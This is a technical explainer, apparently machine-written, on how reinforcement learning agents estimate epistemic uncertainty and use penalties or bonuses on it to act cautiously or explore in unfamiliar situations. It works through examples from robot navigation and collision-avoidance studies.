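# Epistemic uncertainty and caution in learning agents: unfamiliar situations, early training and the cost of too much caution

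## What an agent does not know, and two ways to act on it

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data or knowledge, and more data could remove it. A learning agent (a program that chooses actions, such as the controller of a robot) can estimate its epistemic uncertainty about its current situation, and its designers can make its choice of action depend on that estimate. If they penalize uncertainty, the agent tends to slow down, keep its distance, stay near what it has seen or ask for help when a situation is unfamiliar. They can also add a bonus for uncertainty, which makes the agent seek out unfamiliar situations because it has the most to learn there. Both methods belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn by trial and error, and they conflict most in a new agent, because almost everything is unfamiliar to it.

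### Reward, value and exploration

At each step, a reinforcement learning agent observes a state, selects an action, receives a number called the reward, and arrives in a new state. The state might be a robot's sensor readings and the action a motor command, or the state might be a patient's vital signs and the action a choice of treatment (Steier, 2026, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*). The agent's policy is the rule that maps states to actions. The agent learns by changing its policy to collect more reward over time.

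Since a good action may bring its reward only much later, agents usually learn values as well as rewards. The value of an action in a given state, written Q(s, a), is the total reward that the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. Most algorithms multiply a reward by a discount factor slightly below 1 for each step of delay. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with a factor of 0.99, where a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. Discounting therefore favours faster behaviour, and caution usually slows an agent down.

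An agent has to estimate the values of its actions from what happened when it took them, so it faces a trade-off between exploitation (repeating actions that have worked) and exploration (trying unfamiliar actions to find out what they do). An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate may never discover that the best action is one it tried once and had bad luck with. A simple remedy is to take a random action every so often, but this wastes some trials on actions the agent has nothing left to learn about. A more selective remedy is an exploration bonus, an extra reward for actions the agent has rarely tried. According to *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Sutton introduced the term "bonus" in 1990.

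During training, experience changes the agent's policy, and in deployment the agent uses the resulting policy on the task itself. In much of the research the two are kept separate because the agent trains in a simulator, where a terrible action wastes only computing time. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, point out that for clinical trials, online education and similar uses there may be no accurate simulator of the people involved. The agent then has to learn on real patients or students, and its decisions are most likely to do harm early on, when it knows least. One response is offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed dataset and makes no new trials.

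Regret, the usual measure of learning, does not capture this harm well. It adds up the reward that an agent loses through poor choices while it learns. Steier observes that this suits settings where occasional mistakes are tolerable and the agent will be in use for a long time. A clinical trial is not such a setting, because it cannot keep assigning patients to a harmful treatment for thousands of rounds until the algorithm settles.

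### A known die and an unknown one

Suppose an agent has to predict whether a die will show a six. If it knows the die is fair, the probability is one in six, and no record of earlier rolls will improve the prediction. The remaining uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from randomness in the world itself. If the die may be loaded and the agent does not know how, the probability is also unknown, which adds epistemic uncertainty. *Generalisation of Total Uncertainty in AI* (2024) describes aleatoric uncertainty as uncertainty about what a random draw from a probability distribution will be, and epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty about which distribution is the relevant one.

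More data reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. For a yes-or-no event with estimated probability p after N trials, the standard deviation of the estimate, which measures epistemic uncertainty, is roughly the square root of p(1 − p)/N. If a sixth of a die's rolls so far have been sixes, that is about 0.12 after 10 rolls and 0.012 after 1,000. The standard deviation of a single roll (counting a six as 1 and anything else as 0), which measures aleatoric uncertainty, stays at about 0.37.

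This is why only epistemic uncertainty can signal that a situation is unfamiliar. A fair die that the agent has watched a million times is as unpredictable as it ever was, and there is nothing unfamiliar about it. A corridor that a robot has never entered may contain nothing random at all, only a wall in a fixed place, and yet it is entirely new to the robot. An agent that treated every kind of unpredictability as a warning would avoid the die for ever and could drive into the corridor at full speed. (There can be good reasons to avoid gambles with known odds, but that is risk aversion, and it does not fade as the agent learns.)

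Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, use this distinction to set requirements for a learning agent. The agent's epistemic uncertainty should fall as it trains longer in one environment. At test time, its epistemic uncertainty should be higher in environments very different from those it trained in. Researchers call a situation out of distribution when it is unlike the agent's training data. The agent can only estimate its uncertainty, and a poor estimator can give high confidence even in an out-of-distribution situation.

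The line between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is less firm than the die example suggests. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023), written from a statistician's point of view, argues that which uncertainty counts as reducible depends heavily on how one defines knowledge. With a fast camera and a good model of the throw, an observer could predict part of what otherwise seems random in a roll. In practice, an agent's sensors and model determine where the line falls, and aleatoric uncertainty is whatever would remain if the agent kept collecting the same kind of data indefinitely.

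### Learning about collisions from collisions

A robot that learns by trial and error can find out what an action does only by carrying it out. It must therefore have collisions in order to learn how to avoid them, but a fast collision may wreck it. *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* (Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues, 2017) describes a method in which the robot moves slowly while it knows little, so that its early collisions are harmless, and speeds up as its predictions become reliable. Kahn and colleagues tested the method on a quadrotor and a radio-controlled car.

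The task is usually to get somewhere quickly, so a permanent speed limit would hurt the robot's performance even in places it knows well. The robot has to drive faster as it learns and slow down again when it reaches something unfamiliar. To do this, it needs a measure of how much it doesn't know, and epistemic uncertainty is the natural candidate.

An agent needs to estimate its own uncertainty as well as predict danger. Kahn and colleagues describe a drone learning to fly through a building full of obstacles that meets a scene unlike any in its training. A network trained to predict collisions produces a probability for any input, but for this scene the number may have no basis and may wrongly indicate that the way is clear. The drone would then fly on at speed where a crash is most likely. An uncertainty estimate gives it a reason to slow down even if it has not recognised the obstacle.

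### One signal, with a plus or a minus

Most ways of acting on epistemic uncertainty are variants of one formula:

score of an action = expected reward − λ × uncertainty

Here λ is the penalty weight, the amount subtracted from expected reward for each unit of uncertainty. The agent computes a score for each available action and chooses the action with the highest score. Suppose a robot can use a corridor it knows, with an expected reward of 5 and an uncertainty of 0.5, or a new one, with an expected reward of 6 and an uncertainty of 3.

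| Penalty weight λ | Score, known corridor | Score, new corridor | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 5.5 | 9 | new |
| 0 | 5 | 6 | new |
| 0.4 | 4.8 | 4.8 | either |
| 1 | 4.5 | 3 | known |

When λ is positive, uncertainty lowers an action's value, and above 0.4 this penalty outweighs the new corridor's apparent advantage. When λ is negative, uncertainty raises an action's value, so the new corridor wins by more than its advantage in expected reward. Researchers call the first policy pessimism, because it values an action near the low end of what the agent considers plausible, and the second optimism, because it uses the high end. The agent's knowledge is the same in the top and bottom rows of the table.

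The formula appears in several forms in the literature. Murphy gives the optimistic version as the estimated mean plus a constant times the standard deviation. For offline learning, he gives a conservative reward, R − λu, where u estimates how unreliable the agent's model of the world is. The penalty can also be applied to the value, which is the total future reward the agent expects. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the mean of two value estimates and subtracts β times their standard deviation, where β sets the level of pessimism. The effect of such a weight depends on how the uncertainty is measured. A λ of 1 is mild if the uncertainty estimates run from 0 to 0.1 and severe if they run into the hundreds.

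Jiang and Xie give a short mathematical argument for pessimism using the multi-armed bandit, a problem with a single state and several actions ("arms", after slot machines), each with its own average payoff. The agent has a fixed record of past pulls and must settle on one arm. If it takes the arm with the highest estimated average, it may well choose a poor arm that was pulled only twice and happened to pay out both times. A pessimistic agent instead computes a lower bound L for each arm, which the true average R is very unlikely to fall below, and takes the arm with the highest L. Call this arm a and the truly best arm b. If the bounds hold, R(a) is at least L(a), which is at least L(b), so the loss from choosing wrongly, R(b) − R(a), is at most R(b) − L(b). This is the amount by which the agent underestimated the best arm, and it doesn't depend on how bad the estimates of the other arms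 are. The guarantee is strong only if the record contains many pulls of the best arm.

Optimism has a different justification, which holds only if the agent can keep acting. When the agent takes the arm with the highest plausible payoff, either the arm is good or the trial lowers the estimate. The bonus added for uncertainty is typically proportional to 1/√N for an arm tried N times, so it shrinks with each trial. Murphy notes that strategies of this kind achieve near-optimal regret in many versions of the bandit problem. Jiang and Xie write that optimism encourages an agent to go beyond the data it has, while pessimism encourages it to stay within them.

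Neither pessimism nor optimism is better in general. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) cites a result that pessimistic, optimistic and plain greedy choices are all equally good in the worst case for offline bandits, and that each can beat the others on particular problems. Pessimism does well if the data contain plenty of good actions. If the data contain few, the good actions are the uncertain ones, and optimism may find them. The better choice also depends on how long the agent will be in use, because exploration helps only if the agent has time to use what it learns. In *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning*, Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025) study agents that start with old data and keep learning by acting. They recommend the lower bound for a short deployment and the upper bound for a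 long one. The upper bound leads to too much exploration at first but comes close to the best policy over time.

### Early training and later surprises

Early in training, an agent has little experience and is uncertain about nearly everything. An uncertainty penalty that is the same for every action lowers all the scores equally, so it changes no choice. The penalty affects behavior only if some action is less uncertain than the rest, or if one (such as driving slowly) makes mistakes less harmful. Later, when the agent knows its surroundings, the penalty is close to zero most of the time and rises when something new appears, such as a building with glass walls. The penalty is then much larger for the unfamiliar option than for familiar alternatives, provided that the uncertainty estimate reflects the novelty.

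*Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes* (2026) shows how the effect of caution shrinks as data grows, by comparing two rules on the same learned model. The plain rule picks the action with the highest mean value, and the cautious rule picks the one with the highest mean minus 0.75 standard deviations. The data covered one of the actions poorly. With the smallest sample, the plain rule chose this action in 49.17% of test states and the cautious rule in 23.21%; with the largest, the figures were 2.02% and 0.10%. The gain in policy quality from caution was positive at all five sample sizes, but it fell from 0.053 to 0.004 over the range as the penalty had less to correct.

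In that experiment the researchers supplied the extra data. An agent that learns by acting has to collect its own, and a penalty on uncertainty steers it away from the situations where it lacks data. The penalty can therefore preserve the ignorance that produced it, whereas an exploration bonus shrinks as the agent explores. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly argues that fixed penalties need careful tuning and may restrict exploration once an agent trained on old data begins to act. Evaluating an uncertainty penalty therefore means finding out whether it produces caution where caution is needed, how it affects the agent's learning, and when it makes the agent too cautious.

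## How an agent estimates that a situation is unfamiliar

An uncertainty penalty makes an agent cautious in unfamiliar situations only if the uncertainty estimate is high there. An estimator takes the agent's current observation, usually along with an action it is considering, and returns a number that should be small where the agent has plenty of data and large where it has little. If the estimator used only the observation, the penalty would be the same for every action and would not affect which one the agent chooses. The estimator should also be fast, since a robot may have to choose an action many times a second.

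### Why a network's own variance is not enough

The obvious approach is to have a neural network output two numbers, a prediction μ and a variance σ². For each training example with true outcome y, training commonly minimises

(y − μ)² / 2σ² + ½ log σ²

The first term penalises errors, though less when the variance is large, and the second keeps the variance from growing without limit. For any input, the sum is smallest when σ² equals the average squared error there. In a doorway where a swinging door hits the robot half the time, the network correctly learns a variance of 0.25, which is aleatoric uncertainty.

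If a corridor is missing from the training data, no training example constrains the variance the network predicts there. The prediction depends on weights learned elsewhere and may well be small. Kahn and colleagues ruled out using predicted variance for their robots because it captures the noise in the data and need not rise for unfamiliar inputs. To measure ignorance, an estimator has to measure either how much the prediction would change if training had gone differently or how far the new input lies from the training data.

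### Networks trained on resampled data

An agent can use bootstrapping to estimate its uncertainty. From a dataset of n examples, the designers draw n examples at random with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. They repeat this to get B datasets and train a separate network on each, starting from different random weights. At run time, every network receives the same observation and candidate action. The mean of their outputs is the prediction, and the standard deviation is the uncertainty estimate. Researchers call the set of networks an ensemble and the spread of its outputs ensemble disagreement.

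The method works because any one example has about a 37% chance of being absent from a given resample. If the dataset holds a thousand views of a corridor, every network trains on hundreds of them and the predictions agree. If it holds a single view, about a third of the networks train without it and the predictions scatter. If it holds none, resampling makes no difference, and any disagreement comes from the random starting weights and differences in how the networks extrapolate. Charpentier and colleagues point out that a finite ensemble is not guaranteed to give a meaningful estimate for extreme inputs.

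An ensemble of B networks needs B times as much computation and storage as a single network. Kahn and colleagues used 50 networks in simulation but only 5 on the real robots, which had to react in real time. Using fewer networks makes the uncertainty estimate rougher. If the outputs are roughly normally distributed, a standard deviation calculated from 5 of them has an error of about 35%, compared with about 10% for 50. Sharing most of the network between ensemble members reduces the computation and storage needed. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (Zymla, Thiele and Pitz, 2026) uses a common body with five separate output heads.

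The spread also depends on where in the network designers measure it. A collision predictor usually ends with a function that converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the networks' raw outputs for one action range from −9 to −3, the resulting probabilities range only from about 0.0001 to 0.05, and the disagreement almost vanishes. Kahn and colleagues therefore measured the spread before this last step.

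### Dropout left on at test time

Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step, which keeps the network from fitting its training data too closely. Designers normally turn it off after training. If they leave it on, they can pass the same input through the network K times, with a different random selection each time, and use the spread of the K outputs as an uncertainty estimate. This method requires training and storing only one network, but each estimate takes K passes.

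Kahn and colleagues note that the estimate tends to be too low. Charpentier and colleagues report that it also does not necessarily fall as data accumulate. One explanation is that switching units off changes the output no matter how much the network has learned.

The estimated uncertainty also depends on the dropout rate, which the designers choose. Zymla and colleagues measured this on a model that predicts the movements of a four-legged robot. After an initial period of training, the typical uncertainty two steps ahead was 0.083 with a dropout rate of 10%, 0.179 with 40% and 0.385 with 80%. Changing the rate therefore means retuning the penalty weight. Their training method let the model forecast further ahead as its uncertainty fell. With dropout rates of 10% and 40%, the forecasts mostly stayed at the minimum of four steps, and the method clearly took effect only at 80%. Zymla and colleagues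 preferred the five-head ensemble, which had no such setting to tune.

### Gaussian processes and distance to the data

A Gaussian process starts from an explicit assumption about how similar the outcomes of two situations should be. This assumption takes the form of a kernel, a function that equals 1 for identical situations and falls towards 0 as they grow further apart. From the kernel, the training examples and a new input, the process calculates a mean and a variance. A common kernel is exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance between two inputs and ℓ sets how quickly similarity fades. With a single noise-free training example, the variance at distance d is

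1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²)

The variance is 0 at the example itself, 0.63 at distance ℓ and 0.98 at distance 2ℓ. Once the kernel is fixed, the variance depends on where the training inputs lie, not on the outcomes observed there. In effect, it measures distance to the data, taking every example into account.

Exact Gaussian process calculations take time that grows with the cube of the number of examples, so they are impractical for millions of camera images. Distances between raw images also mean little, because a small turn of the camera changes nearly every pixel. Deep kernel learning addresses both problems. A neural network compresses each observation into a few features, and the Gaussian process runs on those features, using a fixed number of representative points instead of the full dataset. Charpentier and colleagues built such an agent with one Gaussian process per action. It needs only one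 pass through the network to estimate uncertainty, and its variance provably grows far from the training data. However, it doesn't separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

They also tested a posterior network, a type of evidential network. It estimates how densely the training data cover the current features and converts that density into a number of imaginary observations, n. The final estimate is a weighted average of the network's output, with weight n, and a vague starting assumption, with weight 1. The assumption counts for 1% of the result when n is 99 and for nearly all of it when n is close to 0, which makes the uncertainty high.

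Simpler methods directly measure how far a new input is from the training data. A nearest-neighbour estimator stores the training data and returns the distance from the new input to the closest stored example, so its memory use and search time grow with the dataset. The Mahalanobis distance needs only the mean and covariance of the data, which makes it very fast to compute. With one variable, it is the number of standard deviations between the input and the mean. However, it assumes that the data form a single cluster. If a robot has driven only along the left and right edges of a hall, the mean lies in the middle, so the middle has the smallest Mahalanobis distance and is classed as the most familiar place, even though the robot has never been there.

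Kernel density estimation avoids this mistake by adding up a contribution from every stored example, so the empty middle gets a low density. But Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) note in *OOD-RL-Bench* that the method gets worse as the number of input variables grows.

Random network distillation, described in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), needs no stored data at run time. The designers freeze a network with random weights and train a second network to reproduce its outputs on the training observations. The score for a new observation is the gap between the two networks' outputs. This gap is usually larger for observations unlike the training data, because the second network was not trained to match the first on them. Computing the score takes one pass through each network.

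All these distance measures reflect how unusual the input is, whether or not the difference matters to the task. For example, new wallpaper can put a corridor far from the training data without making a collision more likely. The networks in an ensemble trained to predict collisions may still agree with each other if they have learned to ignore wallpaper.

### A hundred predictions at each step

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2018) combined bootstrapping with dropout in an early navigation experiment, in which a simulated vehicle was trained to reach a goal without hitting a pedestrian. Five networks predicted the probability of a collision for each of 11 short movements from the pedestrian's recent positions and velocities. Each network made twenty passes with dropout on, giving a hundred predictions for every movement. Drawing these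 samples took 32 milliseconds on average, and Lütjens and colleagues expected graphics processors to shorten this.

In a simplified test, a network trained only with obstacles on the agent's right was tested with one on its left. The network wrongly predicted that some movements towards the new obstacle were safe, but the spread of its predictions was high in that direction and low elsewhere. The spread therefore showed where the unfamiliar obstacle was, so the agent could steer away from it.

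The full simulation tested the vehicle with four kinds of degraded observations that it had never encountered in training. One added random errors to positions and velocities, with standard deviations of 0.5 metres and 0.5 metres per second. Another dropped a fifth of the observations, a third hid the pedestrian's velocity, and the fourth hid the pedestrian's position.

| Observations of the pedestrian | Variance of collision predictions, summed over the movements |
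|---|---|
| As in training | 0.363 |
| Added noise | 0.820 |
| Velocity masked | 1.37 |
| Observations dropped | 1.93 |
| Position masked | 2.41 |

These figures had standard deviations of 0.03 to 0.13, much smaller than the differences between them. The variance of a probability cannot exceed 0.25, so the total for 11 movements cannot exceed 2.75. With the position masked, the predictions were close to an even split between certain collision and certain safety.

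A higher uncertainty estimate did not mean that caution helped more. With added noise, an agent that penalised uncertainty had fewer collisions than one that ignored it. With dropped observations, the estimate was more than twice as high, but the two agents had about the same number of collisions.

### The pedestrians who did not cooperate

In another test, Lütjens and colleagues used pedestrians who no longer cooperated by moving out of the vehicle's way, as they had during training. The uncertainty estimate did not rise significantly, even though the designers considered this situation new and more dangerous and had introduced the method with a similar example, an uncooperative pedestrian on a personal vehicle.

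Lütjens and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the behaviour was not new to the model. Cooperative pedestrians also walk in a straight line while the vehicle is far away, so the networks had seen many similar tracks and may have generalised from them. The other is that dropout is overconfident, so the uncertainty estimate stayed low when it should have risen. Their measure of spread may also have contributed, since they used the variance of the predicted probabilities, which is small when the predictions are all close to 0 or all close to 1.

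These explanations call for different remedies. If dropout was the problem, a better estimator would have detected the change. If the tracks resembled the training data, even a perfect estimate of epistemic uncertainty would have stayed low at first, and the designers would have needed to add uncooperative pedestrians to the training or impose a separate rule about distance. Counting collisions would help tell the cases apart, because a model that had generalised well would still avoid the pedestrians.

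Either way, an uncertainty penalty responds to what is new to the model, not to danger itself, and what seems new to a person may not be new to the model. If a dangerous situation resembles the training data, only the ordinary prediction of harm can keep the agent safe, and that prediction may be wrong. A harmless change, such as new wallpaper, may slow the agent down needlessly.

### Recent comparisons

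Most comparisons report the AUROC, the probability that an estimator gives a randomly chosen unfamiliar case a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Because the AUROC covers every alarm threshold, it does not measure how many false alarms a deployed agent would raise.

Ensembles have generally done better than dropout on images. In *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026), the models could decline to classify the medical images they were least certain about. On a score summarizing accuracy as more images were set aside, an ensemble reached 0.974 with a standard deviation of 0.002, while dropout reached 0.904 and was far less consistent, with a standard deviation of 0.129. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) found a smaller gap in detecting very different images,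 with an AUROC of 0.863 for a low-compute ensemble, 0.849 for dropout at a rate of 10% and 0.817 at 50%.

The evidence on evidential networks conflicts. Charpentier, who had led the development of posterior networks, found with colleagues that the posterior network and deep kernel learning recognised unfamiliar states very well in three small control tasks, while dropout and ensembles did poorly. In *probly* (2026), a benchmark on photographs, evidential models including the posterior network were among the worst. The difference between the tests may explain part of this conflict. Charpentier and colleagues replaced the agent's observations with pure noise, which lies very far from any training data, and their methods have theoretical guarantees for such distant inputs. An unfamiliar photograph is a subtler case because the network may compress it into features much like those of a familiar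 one. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) notes more generally that AUROC rankings depend on the kind of change in the test as well as the quality of the estimator.

The broadest recent comparison of detectors for control is *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, by Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026). They tested 15 detectors in six simulated environments, including a moon lander, walking robots and a simple video game, with ten separately trained agents in each. They compared every score after a fault with the score at the same moment of a fault-free run, because many scores drift upwards during an episode even when nothing is wrong. In their earlier LunarLander benchmark, one detector's AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.54 under this stricter comparison.

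| Detector | What it measures | Can it rank actions in advance? | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | Fit of the observed change to models run forwards and backwards | No | 0.958 |
| PEDM | Error of an ensemble's prediction of the next state | No | 0.917 |
| Ensemble disagreement | Spread of the predicted next states | Yes | 0.864 |
| Mahalanobis distance, state and action | Distance from the mean of the training data | Yes | 0.862 |
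| Mahalanobis distance, state only | Distance from the mean of the training data | No | 0.827 |
| Kernel density, state only | Density of the training data | No | 0.715 |

ACTI, the method that Mittag and colleagues propose, ranked first and took 1.7 microseconds to score a step, compared with 222 for PEDM. A version with only the forward model did about as well as the full method, which also has a backward model, and Mittag and colleagues recommend the simpler version. Averaging the score over the last 20 steps raised the AUROC by 0.040 at medium fault severity, about the size of ACTI's lead over PEDM.

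ACTI and PEDM can score an action only after its outcome is known. That is enough for an alarm, but an agent using an uncertainty penalty has to compare actions before taking any of them. Of the detectors in the table, only ensemble disagreement and the Mahalanobis distance on states and actions can be used for this directly, and their average scores are nearly equal. An agent with a model of its environment could also apply a state-only detector to the states it predicts. The Mahalanobis distance is much simpler to calculate, but its performance varies more between tasks. Even the state-only version scored higher than ensemble disagreement on a simulated humanoid (0.959 against 0.909), but it scored lower on a swinging two-link arm (0.645 against 0.823).

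These averages cover four kinds of fault: noisy sensors, missing readings, a sudden shift in all the readings and a stuck actuator. None involves a new building or a new kind of obstacle, so the ranking is better supported for broken equipment than for unfamiliar places.

An agent that learns offline mainly needs to recognise actions that its dataset does not contain. In *Beyond Penalization*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) add noise to an action, then restore it with a diffusion model trained to remove noise from the recorded actions. A large error in the restored action indicates that the original was unlike the data. In a simple task with movement along a line, this method separated familiar from unfamiliar actions at every position, while an ensemble often rated unfamiliar actions as familiar and dropout failed to distinguish noise from ignorance. The method's developers ran the comparison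 themselves on a very small problem, but it shows that ensemble disagreement can fail even in a simple case.

Some changes are hard for nearly all detectors to catch. In the LunarLander benchmark, Mittag and colleagues found that the best detector for each change reached an AUROC of 0.999 when the sensors were noisy, 0.697 when the lander's readings arrived up to ten steps late, and 0.636 when the physics changed only while the main engine was firing. Late readings still look like ordinary ones, so measuring their distance from the training data doesn't reveal the delay.

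## How an uncertainty cost changes the chosen action

A planner gives each available action a cost and picks the action with the lowest cost. A robot's response to uncertainty depends on how its designers include the uncertainty estimate in that cost. The robot slows down in unfamiliar places if uncertainty raises the cost of moving fast, and goes around them if uncertainty is itself a cost.

### Slowing down

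The quadrotor that Kahn and colleagues trained chose among 190 straight flights at different angles and speeds. At each step, its planner worked out the cost of all 190, the quadrotor flew the first part of the cheapest one, and the planner began again with a new camera image. The cost of a flight had two parts:

cost = task cost + P × w × speed²

The task cost grows as the drone's velocity moves away from the desired 1.6 metres per second forwards. The rest of the total cost is the cost of a collision multiplied by P, a cautious estimate of the probability of a collision. The weight w sets how much collisions matter compared with the task. The collision cost is proportional to the square of the speed, so a crash at half the speed costs a quarter as much.

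The last step of each collision network, which turns its raw output y into a probability, is the logistic function L(y) = 1/(1 + e^−y). An output of −2 becomes 0.12, for example, and an output of 0 becomes 0.5. Kahn and colleagues take all the outputs for one flight and calculate

P = L(mean + λ × standard deviation)

If λ is 0, P is the ordinary prediction. If λ is positive, disagreement between the networks raises P, even when their average output suggests a clear path.

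The planner adds the spread before applying the logistic function, which would otherwise hide most of it. Suppose three networks output −9, −6 and −3, and λ is 2. The mean is −6 and the standard deviation is 3, so the mean plus two standard deviations is 0 and P is 0.5. If the planner converted the outputs to probabilities first, their mean would be 0.017 and their standard deviation 0.027. Adding two standard deviations would then give only 0.07, and the quadrotor would treat the flight as nearly safe even though its networks strongly disagree.

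A simplified example shows the effect on speed. Assume that the robot can only move forwards, that the networks' mean output and spread are the same at every speed, and that w is 4. The planner then minimises

(v − 1.6)² + 4Pv²

where v is the speed. The minimum is where the derivative, 2(v − 1.6) + 8Pv, equals zero, which gives v = 1.6/(1 + 4P). With a mean output of −2 and a λ of 1, the speeds are as follows.

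| Spread of the outputs | P | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 1.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| Very large | 1 | 0.32 |

The average prediction is the same in every row, so disagreement causes the entire drop in speed. The robot never stops, because P cannot exceed 1. The designers would have to raise w to make it creep or halt when it knows nothing, but that would also slow it down near familiar obstacles. In familiar open space, with a mean of −6 and a spread of 0.5, it moves at 1.57 metres per second, almost the desired speed.

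The formula does not distinguish ignorance from known danger. If every network output 1, P would again be 0.73 and the speed 0.41. The two cases differ only later, because more data can remove the disagreement between networks but not a real obstacle. In Kahn and colleagues' training experiments, a positive λ made high-speed crashes rarer.

### Going round

Slowing down or stopping is not always safe, for example on a highway or near someone who is trying to obstruct the vehicle. Lütjens and colleagues give this as their reason for not multiplying uncertainty by speed. They made the variance of the collision predictions a separate cost instead. With the weights that they reached by the end of training, the cost of a movement was

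200 × variance + 25 × mean collision probability + 2 × time to goal

With the variance capped at 0.25, the uncertainty cost alone can reach 50, twice the cost of a certain collision. The vehicle's possible movements differed in heading, so caution affected how it steered.

Suppose the direct route passes an unfamiliar obstacle and a detour avoids it. The weights below are from Lütjens and colleagues, and the other numbers are invented.

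| | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Mean collision probability | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Variance | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Time to goal | 5 | 8 |
| Cost without the variance term | 12.5 | 18.5 |
| Full cost | 24.5 | 20.5 |

The average collision prediction is the same for both routes. Without the variance term, the vehicle takes the direct route because it is faster. Adding the term makes the vehicle take the detour at its usual speed.

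Lütjens and colleagues compared this vehicle in simulation with one trained with a variance weight of zero. The two did about equally well when observations were like those in training. Besides its advantage with noisy observations, the cautious vehicle had fewer collisions when the pedestrian's position or velocity was hidden. It did not have fewer collisions when observations were missing, but the vehicle without the penalty took longer to reach its goal.

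It is unclear how much of the benefit came from the penalty at test time. The cautious vehicle had also learned from different experience, because a negative variance weight drew it towards uncertain movements for much of its training. A fairer test would run the same trained vehicle with and without the penalty.

### When every option is equally unfamiliar

If the detour in the example also had a variance of 0.06, its full cost would be 30.5. The direct route's full cost would be 6 lower, the same difference as without the variance term. As with any subtracted penalty, a larger weight would not change this difference.

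An agent can therefore lose its caution where it knows least. In a building where nothing resembles its training data, its uncertainty may be equally high in every direction, and it then behaves like an agent with no uncertainty estimate. This may help explain why the penalty didn't reduce collisions for Lütjens and colleagues' vehicle when observations were missing, despite the vehicle's high total uncertainty. The total doesn't show how much the uncertainty differed between movements. But the penalty did reduce collisions when the pedestrian's position was hidden, although the average variance per movement was 0.22, close to the maximum. With a penalty weight of 200, even a small difference in variance can decide which movement the vehicle chooses.

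The speed formula of Kahn and colleagues avoids this problem because it multiplies the uncertainty by the cost of a collision, and a wrong prediction does less harm at lower speeds. In the simplified example, the uncertainty is the same at every speed, yet the robot slows from 1.08 to 0.41 metres per second as the spread grows from 0 to 3. A separate penalty that did not depend on speed would drop out of the derivative and leave the robot at 1.08. Multiplying by the collision cost can only help if the robot has an action that makes wrong predictions less harmful and the designers know in advance which action that is.

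A penalty that is equal at every step can still change the agent's choice if the agent can end its task sooner. With a penalty of 1 per step, a 15-step route incurs 5 more than a 10-step route, so the agent prefers the shorter route even if both are equally unfamiliar. This effect disappears when the number of steps is fixed. Zeng, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforced Imitative Trajectory Planning for Urban Automated Driving*, trained a driving planner on a reward with an uncertainty penalty summed over the steps of each plan. Their measure of uncertainty has a constant aleatoric part, set to 1, and an epistemic part that varies. The constant adds the same amount to every plan's penalty, so only the epistemic part can change which plan scores best.

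### Penalties, bounds, worst cases and thresholds

Designers have four common ways to make a choice depend on uncertainty:

- A subtracted penalty takes away λ times some measure of ignorance, often a variance.
- A lower confidence bound takes away a number of standard deviations of the predicted reward. If the predictions are well calibrated and follow a normal distribution, the true reward falls more than 1.64 standard deviations below the mean only 5% of the time.
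- A worst-case rule gives each action the lowest value that any network in the ensemble predicts for it.
- A hard threshold ignores uncertainty up to a limit and rules out any action above it. If no action is left, a fallback controller takes over.

The table below applies all four to the two corridors from the first example. The known corridor has an expected reward of 5 and a spread of 0.5. The new one has an expected reward of 6, and its spread varies. λ and the number of standard deviations are both 1. The worst-case figures are what five networks would give on average if their predictions followed a normal distribution.

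| Corridor and spread | Variance penalty | Lower bound | Worst of five | Threshold at 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known, 0.5 | 4.75 | 4.50 | 4.42 | 5 |
| New, 0.5 | 5.75 | 5.50 | 5.42 | 6 |
| New, 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 4.84 | 6 |
| New, 2 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 3.67 | 6 |
| New, 3 | −3.00 | 3.00 | 2.51 | Ruled out |

With the variance penalty, the agent switches to the known corridor once the spread passes about 1.1. It switches at about 1.4 with the worst case, 1.5 with the lower bound and 2.5 with the threshold. Other weights would change this order, but not how each method responds to the spread. The variance penalty grows with the square of the spread, so it has little effect when disagreement is small and outweighs the reward when disagreement is large. The lower bound and the worst case fall linearly as the spread grows, while the threshold has no effect until the spread reaches the limit, and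 then rules the action out.

Radic Webster and Flach (2021), in *Risk Sensitive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning using Uncertainty Guided Planning*, tested a subtracted variance penalty on a simulated cart that balances a pole. They trained an ensemble of networks to predict the cart's movements, after removing all data in which the pole leaned more than 6 degrees to one side. The planner simulated many sequences of actions and penalised those for which the networks' predictions diverged. Because predictions always diverge more at later steps, the planner divided each variance by the average variance at the same number of steps ahead. Without this correction, the penalty would have fallen mostly on distant predictions rather than unfamiliar states.

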